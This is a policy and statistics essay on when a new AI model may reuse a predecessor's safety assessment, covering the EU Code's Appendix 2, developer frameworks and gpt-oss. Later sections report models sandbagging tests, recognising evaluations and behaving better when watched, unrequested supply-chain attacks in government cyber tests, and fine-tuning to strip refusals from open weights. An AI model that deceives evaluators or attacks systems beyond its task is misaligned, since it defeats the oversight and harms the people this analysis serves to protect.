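Most other duties remain. The company must still go through the full process itself, monitor the model after release, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain how both models meet the conditions (Measure 7.3) and why no external evaluator took part (Measure 7.4). The company must also update the report outside the six-month cycle if something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

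Commitment 6, on protecting the model from theft, has an exemption that does not use Appendix 2. It covers any model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable parameters. The downloadable model doesn't have to be safe, because the exemption concerns only whether a thief would gain anything.

### The safety margin

The company must include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" when it compares benchmark scores, looks for known differences and judges how well it understands the reference. A safety margin makes the test harder to pass when the evidence is uncertain, unlike the margin in a drug trial, which allows some loss. The requirement does not apply to the condition on new scenarios.

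Suppose both models answer 60% of 200 benchmark questions correctly. If the two results are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} = 0.096$$

The new model could therefore be almost 10 percentage points better than the reference, even though their scores are equal. Reducing the margin of error to 1 point would take about 18,400 questions per model. Comparing the models question by question, as in the earlier chatbot example, makes the estimate more precise. If they differ on 10% of the questions, the margin of error falls to 4.4 points, and about 3,800 questions would be enough to reduce it to 1 point. With only 200 questions, the test could rule out a gain of more than 1 point only if the new model scored at least about 3.4 points below the reference.

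Without an allowance for chance, a new model exactly as capable as the reference model would almost always fail the benchmark condition. It has an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark, so across five independent benchmarks, ignoring ties, it would score higher on at least one about 97% of the time. The condition therefore depends on the "negligible margin of error", but the chapter gives no number for that margin or for the safety margin, so a company could choose both after seeing the scores.

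Measure 4.1 of the chapter gives some help. It requires another safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, and one factor it mentions is how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A company could apply this to Appendix 2 by checking how often its light-weight benchmarks agreed with the fuller evaluations it ran on earlier models. If the benchmarks often missed a gain that the fuller evaluations found, the company should require a much lower score or not use the exemption.

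### When a reference loses its status

A reference can stop qualifying, for instance if an incident gives reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it, or to complete everything the exemption let it skip.

This rule is stricter than FDA's for medical devices because the loss also affects models already on sale. Existing FDA clearances remain valid even if FDA removes the predicate device from the market.

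Six months is still a long time in this field, since METR's evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were only three months apart. A company might replace the dependent model before the deadline without any external evaluator having tested it under the Code.

However, the six months apply only to the missing parts of the assessment and don't permit a company to keep selling a dangerous model. If the risks turn out to be unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the company to act, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model. The Code also lists an incident involving a similar model as a possible ground for updating the Model Report, and its glossary counts a safe reference model as similar. So after a serious incident with the reference model, the company should re-examine the dependent model well before the deadline.

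Appendix 2 does not specify who decides that a reference has lost its status. In practice the company will usually have to notice this itself, and it has little incentive to look for reasons to remove its own exemption.

### A small successor with new tools

Suppose a company has put a large model that can only write text through the full process. The company then develops a smaller, cheaper model that gets the same benchmark scores but can also browse the web and run programs.

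For cyberattacks, the small model probably fails the first condition. The large model could explain how to break into a network, while the small one might break in on its own. The company could avoid this conclusion by describing the scenario broadly enough to cover both cases, for example as "the model helps somebody attack a network". FDA reviewers face the same difficulty when they decide whether a new technology raises a different question of safety.

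The equal scores may also be invalid. The company has to run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, and the standards for those evaluations include tool access that matches the expected use. Written questions answered without tools would not meet those standards. If the small model answers 50% of cyber questions without tools but solves 65% of the tasks with them, the 65% score is the relevant one.

Even if the scores with tools were equal, the company would know of a difference in affordances. It would have to show that the difference could not foreseeably and materially raise the risk, which would be hard for a model that can run programs on the internet.

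The result may vary by risk. The model would probably fail on loss of control for the same reason as on cyberattacks. It might pass on manipulation if the browser can read pages but not post to them, and fail otherwise. If the new tool were only a calculator, the model might well pass on all four risks. If it failed only on cyberattacks and loss of control, the company would need external evaluators for those two risks and would also lose the exemption from six-monthly updates.

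The company couldn't avoid this by testing the small model without its tools. When comparing models, the chapter treats versions with different tools as separate, so the version with the browser needs its own comparison. The company also couldn't avoid it by releasing the model first and adding the browser later. New tools that materially change what a model can do are grounds for updating the Model Report, and if the company makes the change on purpose, it must finish the full process before customers get the new version.

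The rule works fairly well in this example because the difference is obvious and the company knows about it. It works less well when the difference is hard to see.

### Older models accepted by date

A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can be a reference even if nobody ever judged its systemic risks acceptable. Congress made a similar exception for medical devices in 1976. The practical reason in both cases was that nobody could have followed rules that didn't exist yet. Without this exception for older models, no company would have had a reference model at the start.

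The other two conditions still apply to these older models. But the absence of reasonable grounds for concern is reassuring only if somebody looked for problems, and a model can meet that condition without any testing.

This weakness matters less as models improve. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu about the chapter's publication named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models then on the EU market. METR's time horizons show that the leading models have since moved far beyond o3. A developer could not claim that a new flagship model is no more capable than o3, but might be able to claim this of a small, cheap model. A model far enough behind the leaders may fall outside the chapter, because the AI Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

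Better testing methods could raise an old reference model's score and let new models pass that would have failed before. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings. Suppose a company accepted a 2025 model that scored 13% on a dangerous task, then retested it with a better harness and got 38%. A new model that scores 35% would now pass. The comparison between the two models is fair, but the company accepted the old one based on its 13% score. Before using 38% as the reference, the company should ask whether the old model is still acceptable. A model accepted because of its release date may have no earlier assessment to revise.

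### Minor increases and chains of references

The chapter doesn't define a "minor" increase in ability, but it does require that such increases not materially raise the risk. The company makes that judgement, and unlike the railway rules on small changes, Appendix 2 doesn't require it to add up the increases it has already disregarded.

How much this matters depends on whether a model that received the exemption can become a reference for later models. Suppose model A went through the full process and scores 50% on a benchmark. Model B scores 52%, and the company disregards the gain as minor. If the company can then use B as the reference for model C, which scores 54%, the gain is again only 2 points, and the drift seen in drug trials can begin. If it has to use A, it must explain why a 4-point gain is still minor.

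Appendix 2 doesn't settle whether B can be a reference. A company could argue that B completed the full process, because it went through all four steps and was exempt from external evaluation under the chapter. The six-month rule supports the opposite reading. When a reference loses its status, the company must complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for each dependent model. If those parts belong to the full process, then B, which skipped them, has not completed it and can't be a reference.

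The second argument seems stronger. The chapter also calls for interpretation in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a chain of lightly tested models would work against that purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the chapter by its wording, context and purpose. Interpreted the same way, Appendix 2 should require every reference model to have gone through the full process without exemptions, apart from the older models accepted by date. The AI Office could settle this by adding a one-sentence clarification.

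If the stricter reading is wrong, the six-month rule also becomes hard to apply to chains. If A lost its status as a reference, the company would have to find a new reference for B or complete B's assessment. C's reference is B, so whether C is affected would depend on whether B had also lost its status in the meantime.

### Abilities and tendencies

Two equally capable models can differ in how often they deceive users or break rules. The chapter calls such tendencies propensities and lists them as a source of risk. But the benchmark condition is mainly about capability, as its exception for "minor increases in capabilities" shows. The condition on known differences covers propensities, but a company that hasn't run suitable tests won't know of any differences in them.

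Measure 3.2 does not fully close this gap. It requires evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" could allow a company to test capabilities alone. But the safety margin has to reflect missing information, so a company with no data on the new model's tendencies should find it harder to claim the status. The required open-ended testing might also reveal a change in behaviour that nobody had thought to measure.

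Propensities can change a lot between versions. In the agent benchmark in the first section, GPT-5.5 broke rules more than three times as often as GPT-5.1. If two equally capable models differed by that much, light-weight tests of biology or coding would not detect the difference. The problem is greatest for loss of control, where the danger depends as much on a model's propensities as on its capabilities.

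A low capability score can also result from a bad propensity. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms would be more likely to meet the benchmark condition than an honest one. The chapter requires evaluation methods that minimise this risk, but METR's search for such behaviour in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max produced only weak evidence.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, adds that benchmark scores do not map clearly to the ability to cause real-world harm. A company that wants to use the exemption for loss of control should therefore run at least one behavioural test, such as the rule-breaking scenarios, on both models under the same conditions. A few hundred paired runs would reveal a change as large as the one between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, but not a small one.

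### How companies can use the clause

The August 2025 version of METR's template closely follows the conditions in Appendix 2, but differs from the chapter in two ways that favour the company. One is that the company looks for signs of unacceptable risk from a reference model only in monitoring after release and in incident reports, while the chapter counts any reasonable grounds for believing the risk is unacceptable. For example, the template might not count a worrying result from a university's experiment, which the chapter would.

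The template also lets a company carry out "lighter-touch evaluations" of a similarly safe model. The chapter lists an exemption only from outside evaluations, not from the company's own, so a company that copied this part of the template could be doing less than it promised when it signed the Code. But the template does commit the company to watching for unexpected abilities and to revising its decision if new information appears.

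The November version mentions the status in connection with external evaluation, outsiders' access after release and the six-monthly reassessment, and the chapter supports all three. METR says in that version that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so adopting the template would not by itself show that a company has done enough.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies rely on the clause. According to Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety work aligns with the Code. But general alignment doesn't show whether a company has treated any particular model as similarly safe. A company must justify that status in the Model Report, which it need not publish in full, and the status can remove the duty to publish a summary.

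The AI Office discusses how to apply the Code with signatories in a taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that a meeting on 17 July 2026 covered the "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' frameworks. Under these clauses, a company might go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This advice does not apply directly to Appendix 2, which requires a reference model with no sign of unacceptable risk, because a marginal-risk clause uses a possibly dangerous model as its reference. It does suggest that the Office would be wary of a company that routinely used comparisons to avoid its duties.

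### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, require corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Running its own evaluation would be the most direct way to check a claim that two models are similar, because the Office could give both models the same tasks and add tests of behaviour that the company left out.

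The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mondaq reports that one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

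The similarity status can remove the duty to have external evaluations and reduces what a company must do after release. A company that relied on the status would therefore probably have to explain why it met the conditions if it received a request for information, and incorrect or misleading answers can lead to fines. But a request is an early step and doesn't show that the Office has found a breach or accepted anyone's reasoning.

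Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, criticises the wider system because the Office has to enforce terms that the companies partly define. "Negligible", "minor" and "material" in Appendix 2 are such terms. She argues that companies make important choices, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as choices. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For Appendix 2, a company could publish the name of its reference model, the benchmarks, both sets of scores and the largest gain it was prepared to disregard.

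## AI developers: when a new model relies on its predecessor's assessment

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary safety framework, separate from the EU's Code. Each framework includes rules for when a new model needs a full safety assessment and when the company can rely on an earlier one. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full assessment, and a developer can release more than one model in that time.

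### What triggers a full assessment

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first ran quick tests to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have a comprehensive assessment. Either of these was enough:

- A gain of at least four times in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas. This means an improvement as large as Anthropic would expect from training the older model with four times the computing power.
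- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, measured by the calendar because Anthropic had no better way to add them up.

If neither applied, "no further testing is necessary", although the executive in charge of the policy could still order an assessment.

Each new model was compared with the last one to have a comprehensive assessment, so small gains accumulated. If each update multiplied effective compute by 1.5, the total would reach 3.4 times the assessed model's after three updates and 5.1 times after four, at which point an assessment was required. The count then started again, as it does under the railway rule on additionality.

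A model could gain almost fourfold without a new assessment because the last assessment was supposed to leave room for improvement. Anthropic had to show that the earlier model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level even with better prompting and tools, and to forecast informally how much scores would rise before the next round. The first version of the policy had required a fixed sixfold buffer. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that it couldn't predict the buffer with confidence, and that it extended the time limit from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. Anthropic therefore had to judge how much room to leave, although the trigger for a new assessment was numerical. If a model was only just below a dangerous level, Anthropic could limit further training to a less than fourfold gain.

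OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability that existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. Incremental updates and smaller models distilled from larger ones are covered only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A model derived from one below the "High" level usually needs no extra safety measures. Every covered model undergoes automated tests, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether deeper tests are necessary.

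OpenAI's triggers also include a change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its trained parameters. This addition is important, as Ariane 5 shows. Its inertial unit was practically the same as Ariane 4's, so a rule triggered only by changes to the unit would have required almost no assessment.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the newest listed on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, requires a full assessment before the first outside release of each new frontier model. Low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. A later version of the same model needs another assessment only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the gain could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. A large improvement therefore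 may not require a full assessment if the model is still far from a dangerous level.

| Framework | What triggers a full assessment | Reference point | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A fourfold gain in effective compute, or the time limit | Last model with a comprehensive assessment | Six months of improvements |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A plausible chance of reaching a level that existing safeguards don't address | Existing reports on abilities and safeguards | None stated |
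| Google, version 3.1 | A new frontier model, or a later version with a gain that could undermine the earlier case | Last version with a full assessment | None stated |

A company has to do some testing to find out whether it can skip the rest, and its choice of quick test affects which changes it detects. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on virology papers. The chatbot's general benchmark scores might not change, even though it now knows much more about dangerous viruses. Anthropic's quick tests covered risky areas and had a fair chance of detecting this. Google's first check uses the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores. Google may add light tests of dangerous abilities, which are the tests that matter for a specialised update like this one, but it doesn't have to.

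### Anthropic's change to periodic reports

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and internal models that pose significant extra risks. A release doesn't need its own report, but if the model is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis.

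By July, under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic was to compare a new model with every model whose relevant risks it had publicly analysed, including in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests when it is released. Suppose the latest Risk Report covers model A. Anthropic then analyses model B, which is much stronger, in a system card, and model C is slightly stronger than B. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would compare C with A and have to publish a new discussion, whereas under version 3.4 it would compare C with B and might not have to. The reference point can therefore move with each model Anthropic analyses between Risk Reports. The next report limits this drift because it has to cover all three models if they are still in public use, but it could be up to six months away.

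The rule in version 2.2 determined when Anthropic had to test a model, while the rule in version 3.4 determines when it has to publish an analysis. A Risk Report must still include evaluations of every model it covers, but Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

The word "significantly" has no number attached. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and argues that it rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. The criticism is fair, but the old number was less reliable than it looked, because Anthropic described measuring effective compute as an open research question and outsiders had no way to check the measurement. Version 3.4 of the policy still has a deadline, which outsiders can check.

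The definitions of danger have also changed, which is a bigger obstacle to comparing one report with the next. In February, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. By July, the threshold was met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic also clarified that a steady rate of progress would not count, even if AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. A model below February's threshold was therefore not necessarily below July's. Anthropic would have to check the old evidence against the new definition before reusing the earlier verdict.

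### Inherited verdicts in system cards

For example, Anthropic shortened its assessment of Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. Anthropic reported in the system card that the model met neither trigger when compared with Claude Opus 4, so the policy required no new assessment. The company ran automated tests anyway and kept the stricter safeguards it had introduced for Opus 4.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in biology, like its other recent models, and applied the safeguards already in use for GPT-5, according to the model's November 2025 system card. "High" here means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, or new tests of safeguards, beyond those already in place.

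Developers sometimes impose restrictions like this without evidence that a model is dangerous. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. It took this precaution in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. A successor's inherited classification may therefore reflect OpenAI's uncertainty about the earlier model rather than a finding that it had crossed the threshold.

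Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it wanted. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's abilities. This made Opus 4.5 a fixed reference for deciding which later models needed a report, and Anthropic published one for Opus 4.6.

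### Why a wrong pass costs more than a wrong restriction

If a company wrongly treats a harmless model as dangerous, the model is less useful. Biologists get refusals to reasonable questions, and the company spends money on safeguards it didn't need. If the company wrongly treats a dangerous model as harmless, people could die. Let $C_R$ be the cost of restricting a safe model and $C_P$ the cost of passing a dangerous one. When no further test is available, restriction is the better choice if the probability that the model is dangerous is above:

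$$p^* = \frac{C_R}{C_R + C_P}$$

If a wrong pass does 50 times as much harm as a wrong restriction, $p^*$ is 1/51, or about 2%. A company can then justify an inherited restriction if it can't get the probability that the successor is dangerous below 2%, even if it doesn't believe the successor is dangerous. An inherited pass needs much stronger evidence, which must show that the probability is below 2% for the new model, not just for the old one.

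The thresholds in Anthropic's 2025 policy do not fully reflect this asymmetry. A pass could carry over to a model with almost four times the effective compute of the one Anthropic had assessed. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would not train another model with "comparable or greater capabilities", defined as at least as much effective compute. That pause would not have covered a model with 0.9 times the effective compute, although the difference could easily be measurement error. A more cautious rule would extend restrictions to slightly weaker models and passes only to models that were no stronger. The fourfold allowance made sense only if the earlier assessment had left a large enough safety margin to cover the increase.

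A company that carries over the safeguards for High to every new model is also assuming that none has reached the next level, which OpenAI calls Critical. That assumption failed for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, seven months after OpenAI first treated a model as High in that area. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level.

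The precaution led OpenAI to pause a significant number of Astra-related and cyber-related research workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But if OpenAI had kept the High classification until it had proof, it would have worked for more than three weeks on a Critical model with safeguards meant for a weaker one. Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed this problem by requiring that whenever a model moved up to stricter safeguards, the company also test whether the model needed the level above those.

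OpenAI is rewriting its framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. In the 2025 version, it promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before it had such a model.

### Successors that tested worse

The triggers in these frameworks are mostly increases in capability. If a new model is no more capable than the old one, the company can usually rely on the earlier assessment. Relying on it assumes that the new model also behaves at least as well, which the agent benchmark in the first section showed isn't always true.

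The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found another exception in September 2026. It gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol cyber tasks in a simulated network and counted how often they carried out a supply-chain attack without being asked. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with software that other organisations rely on, and so reaches targets outside the task. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports these attacks in 29.2% of Astra's runs and 6.3% of Sol's. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

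A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Even with that few runs, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 8 to 37 percentage points, assuming the runs were independent. Repeated runs of the same scenario may not be independent, which would make the interval wider.

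OpenAI's own test of going beyond an authorised target ranked the two models the other way round, with 0% for Astra and 48% for Sol. Both results could be correct. AISI's tasks may have created a different temptation from OpenAI's, or OpenAI may have improved Astra between the version AISI tested and the one in its own results. Training after the Hugging Face attack may also have taught Astra to avoid situations that resemble that attack, without changing what it does elsewhere. A developer could have used the 0% to argue that Astra was safer than its predecessor, or the AISI result to argue the opposite. A claim that a successor is "at least as safe" needs more than one test of the behaviour, preferably including one that the developer didn't design.

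Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.1 was not necessarily worse than GPT-6, since OpenAI may have raised its standard after the summer's incidents. But the version number suggests a small update, which a company might release on the strength of its predecessor's assessment. A trigger for new tests based only on ability could have missed the problem.

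An earlier verdict can also turn out to be wrong about the old models. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" in its August Risk Report. The rating covers the risk that a model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions. The change came between the releases of Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but Anthropic based it on recent security incidents, including cyberattacks by three of its models during tests, and not on a measured difference between those two models. If Opus 5.5 had inherited the rating that was current when Opus 5 came out, Anthropic would have been using a rating it no longer believed.

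The same Risk Report contained another correction. Anthropic disclosed a gap in its bioweapon filters and downgraded its own verdict from February, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Any assessment that assumed the filters were always on would have overstated the protection, and so would any later assessment that relied on it. Anthropic's current policy requires each report to review noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those described in the previous report. This makes such errors more likely to be disclosed, although disclosure can take months.

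Anthropic also reasons from old models to new ones. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier models suggests that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

A good record is evidence, but it is weak on its own. Suppose a company had found no such problem in 15 earlier models, and its tests would have detected one. Even if all the models were independent products of the same process, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next model has the problem would be about 18%. Anthropic also cites deliberate attempts to train misaligned models, the way it trained the current ones, and direct tests of their alignment. But it lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken both the record and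 the direct tests.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models can tell the two apart. The study gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. The models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats, which matters because tests for unauthorised attacks use agents. The study asked the models to look for signs of a test, so the result measures how well they can recognise one, not how often they do so unprompted.

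*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) reports that training OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, for example by hiding mistakes or secretly breaking rules, reduced its rate of covert actions across 26 tests from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, awareness of a test reduced covert actions and lack of awareness increased them. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests. A developer that used the 0.4% as a reference point for its next model might therefore be relying on a figure that understates how often the trained o3 would act covertly outside tests.

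Let r be the share of test runs that a model recognises, u its rate of bad behaviour when it doesn't recognise the test, and a its rate when it does. The measured rate is:

$$m = (1-r)u + ra$$

Suppose every model behaves perfectly in a test it recognises, so a is zero, and that in real use it behaves as it does in an unrecognised test:

| | Tests recognised | Rate in real use | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
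| Old model | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| New model 1 | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| New model 2 | 90% | 15% | 1.5% |

With a pass mark of "no worse than 2%", the developer would reject new model 1, which is exactly as safe as the old model but looks four times worse, and release new model 2, which is less safe than the old model but looks better. More runs would make the results more precise without correcting the error.

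The best remedy is to test both models in conditions they can't easily distinguish from real use. OpenAI's test with real conversations, described in the section on METR, is one way to do this. The developer would have to run the old model through the same test, because its earlier 2% result came from conditions it mostly recognised as tests.

If the developer only has the old logs, it can try to leave out the runs in which the model noticed the test. In 1,000 runs of the old model, there would be 20 cases of bad behaviour, all among the 200 runs it didn't recognise as tests. Counting only those 200 runs gives the true rate of 10%. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. If the developer could identify only half of the 800 recognised runs, it would count 20 cases in the remaining 600 and get 3.3%, a third of the true rate.

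OpenAI plans for the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous abilities. If OpenAI can't overcome this, it will use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. The same approach would suit tests of behaviour. A developer that couldn't tell how often the old model recognised its tests could treat the measured 2% as a minimum, which is enough to justify keeping a restriction on the next model but not to justify a pass.

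## Open-weight release: gpt-oss compared with models already public

A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model. Neither works for an open-weight model, because everyone who downloaded it can keep a working copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is no way to roll back all the copies or ensure they receive safety updates. Users can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

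Meeting a pass mark based on how the released version behaves is therefore weak evidence of safety. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound and promises to reassess as elicitation improves. A worrying reassessment can lead to new safeguards for a closed model but would come too late for an open-weight one, so the test before release has to estimate what a skilled, hostile user could do with the model.

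### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the upper limit of how far the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could be misused. They trained it further to stop refusing requests, and then to become as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

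Removing the refusals was not difficult, and the model could keep its general abilities while its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%. On one test about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat human experts, who scored about 20%. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed the higher score.

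The researchers used OpenAI's o3 as the closed comparison model, with a version without refusals for biology. The open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which they tested without hostile training. They also asked SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, to help run four outside tests.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
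|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how in biology | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of SecureBio's four tests | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
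| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The lead of 3 to 5 points is small for tests of this size. One of SecureBio's tests had 101 questions. If two models each answer about half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores is almost 14 points. Averaging four tests and giving both models the same questions narrow this margin, but the lead could still be partly due to chance.

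In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and no other method the researchers tried added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but on a live network they would probably attract attention. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early.

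Both models scored 0% on the simulated networks, so this result can't be used to rank them. It is still informative about their absolute level, because four of the five networks were meant to be easy and Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to solve all five.

### Below o3, and little above other open models

OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its High level in both fields. If gpt-oss can do no more than o3 even after hostile training, it is below High too. This argument doesn't depend on what other open models have been released, so it is not a marginal-risk claim. It holds only if OpenAI judged o3 correctly and o3 is the stronger model. OpenAI's tests support the second condition better than SecureBio's, in which the two models were about equal.

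A High rating would probably have ruled out the release. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys a model rated High. The safeguards it lists against malicious users are mainly refusals, monitoring and restricting access to trusted people, none of which would work reliably once the weights were public. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, but it seems to have achieved little here. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous content and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that halving.

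The marginal-risk claim is that gpt-oss adds little risk beyond that of models anyone could already download. It rests on a comparison with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and covers only biology because the cyber tests included no open model. The comparison doesn't show that the existing level of risk is acceptable. If all three models could already have guided a novice through making a biological weapon, gpt-oss could have done the same and still passed.

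The researchers also used o3 to estimate what attackers could already get from closed models by evading their safeguards. They call this estimate an upper bound because it assumes the evasion works perfectly. This baseline favors the developer, because the higher the estimate of what attackers can already do, the less a new model seems to add.

Both comparisons contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, but the study alone did not determine the final judgement on risk, which also depended on threat models and available safeguards. Wallace and colleagues gave the difference from existing models more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI could do so little once gpt-oss was public.

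### The argument for marginal risk

The *International AI Safety Report* describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by what a release adds to existing alternatives. Suppose 100 people would use a new open model to cause harm, and 98 of them could do the same with one already available. Withholding the new model would stop at most two of them, and it would deprive everyone else of the benefits, which according to the report include safety research and easier detection of flaws.

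People can agree on that and still choose different baselines. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step method from an earlier paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that would exist without open models.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk from releasing the weights.
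5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

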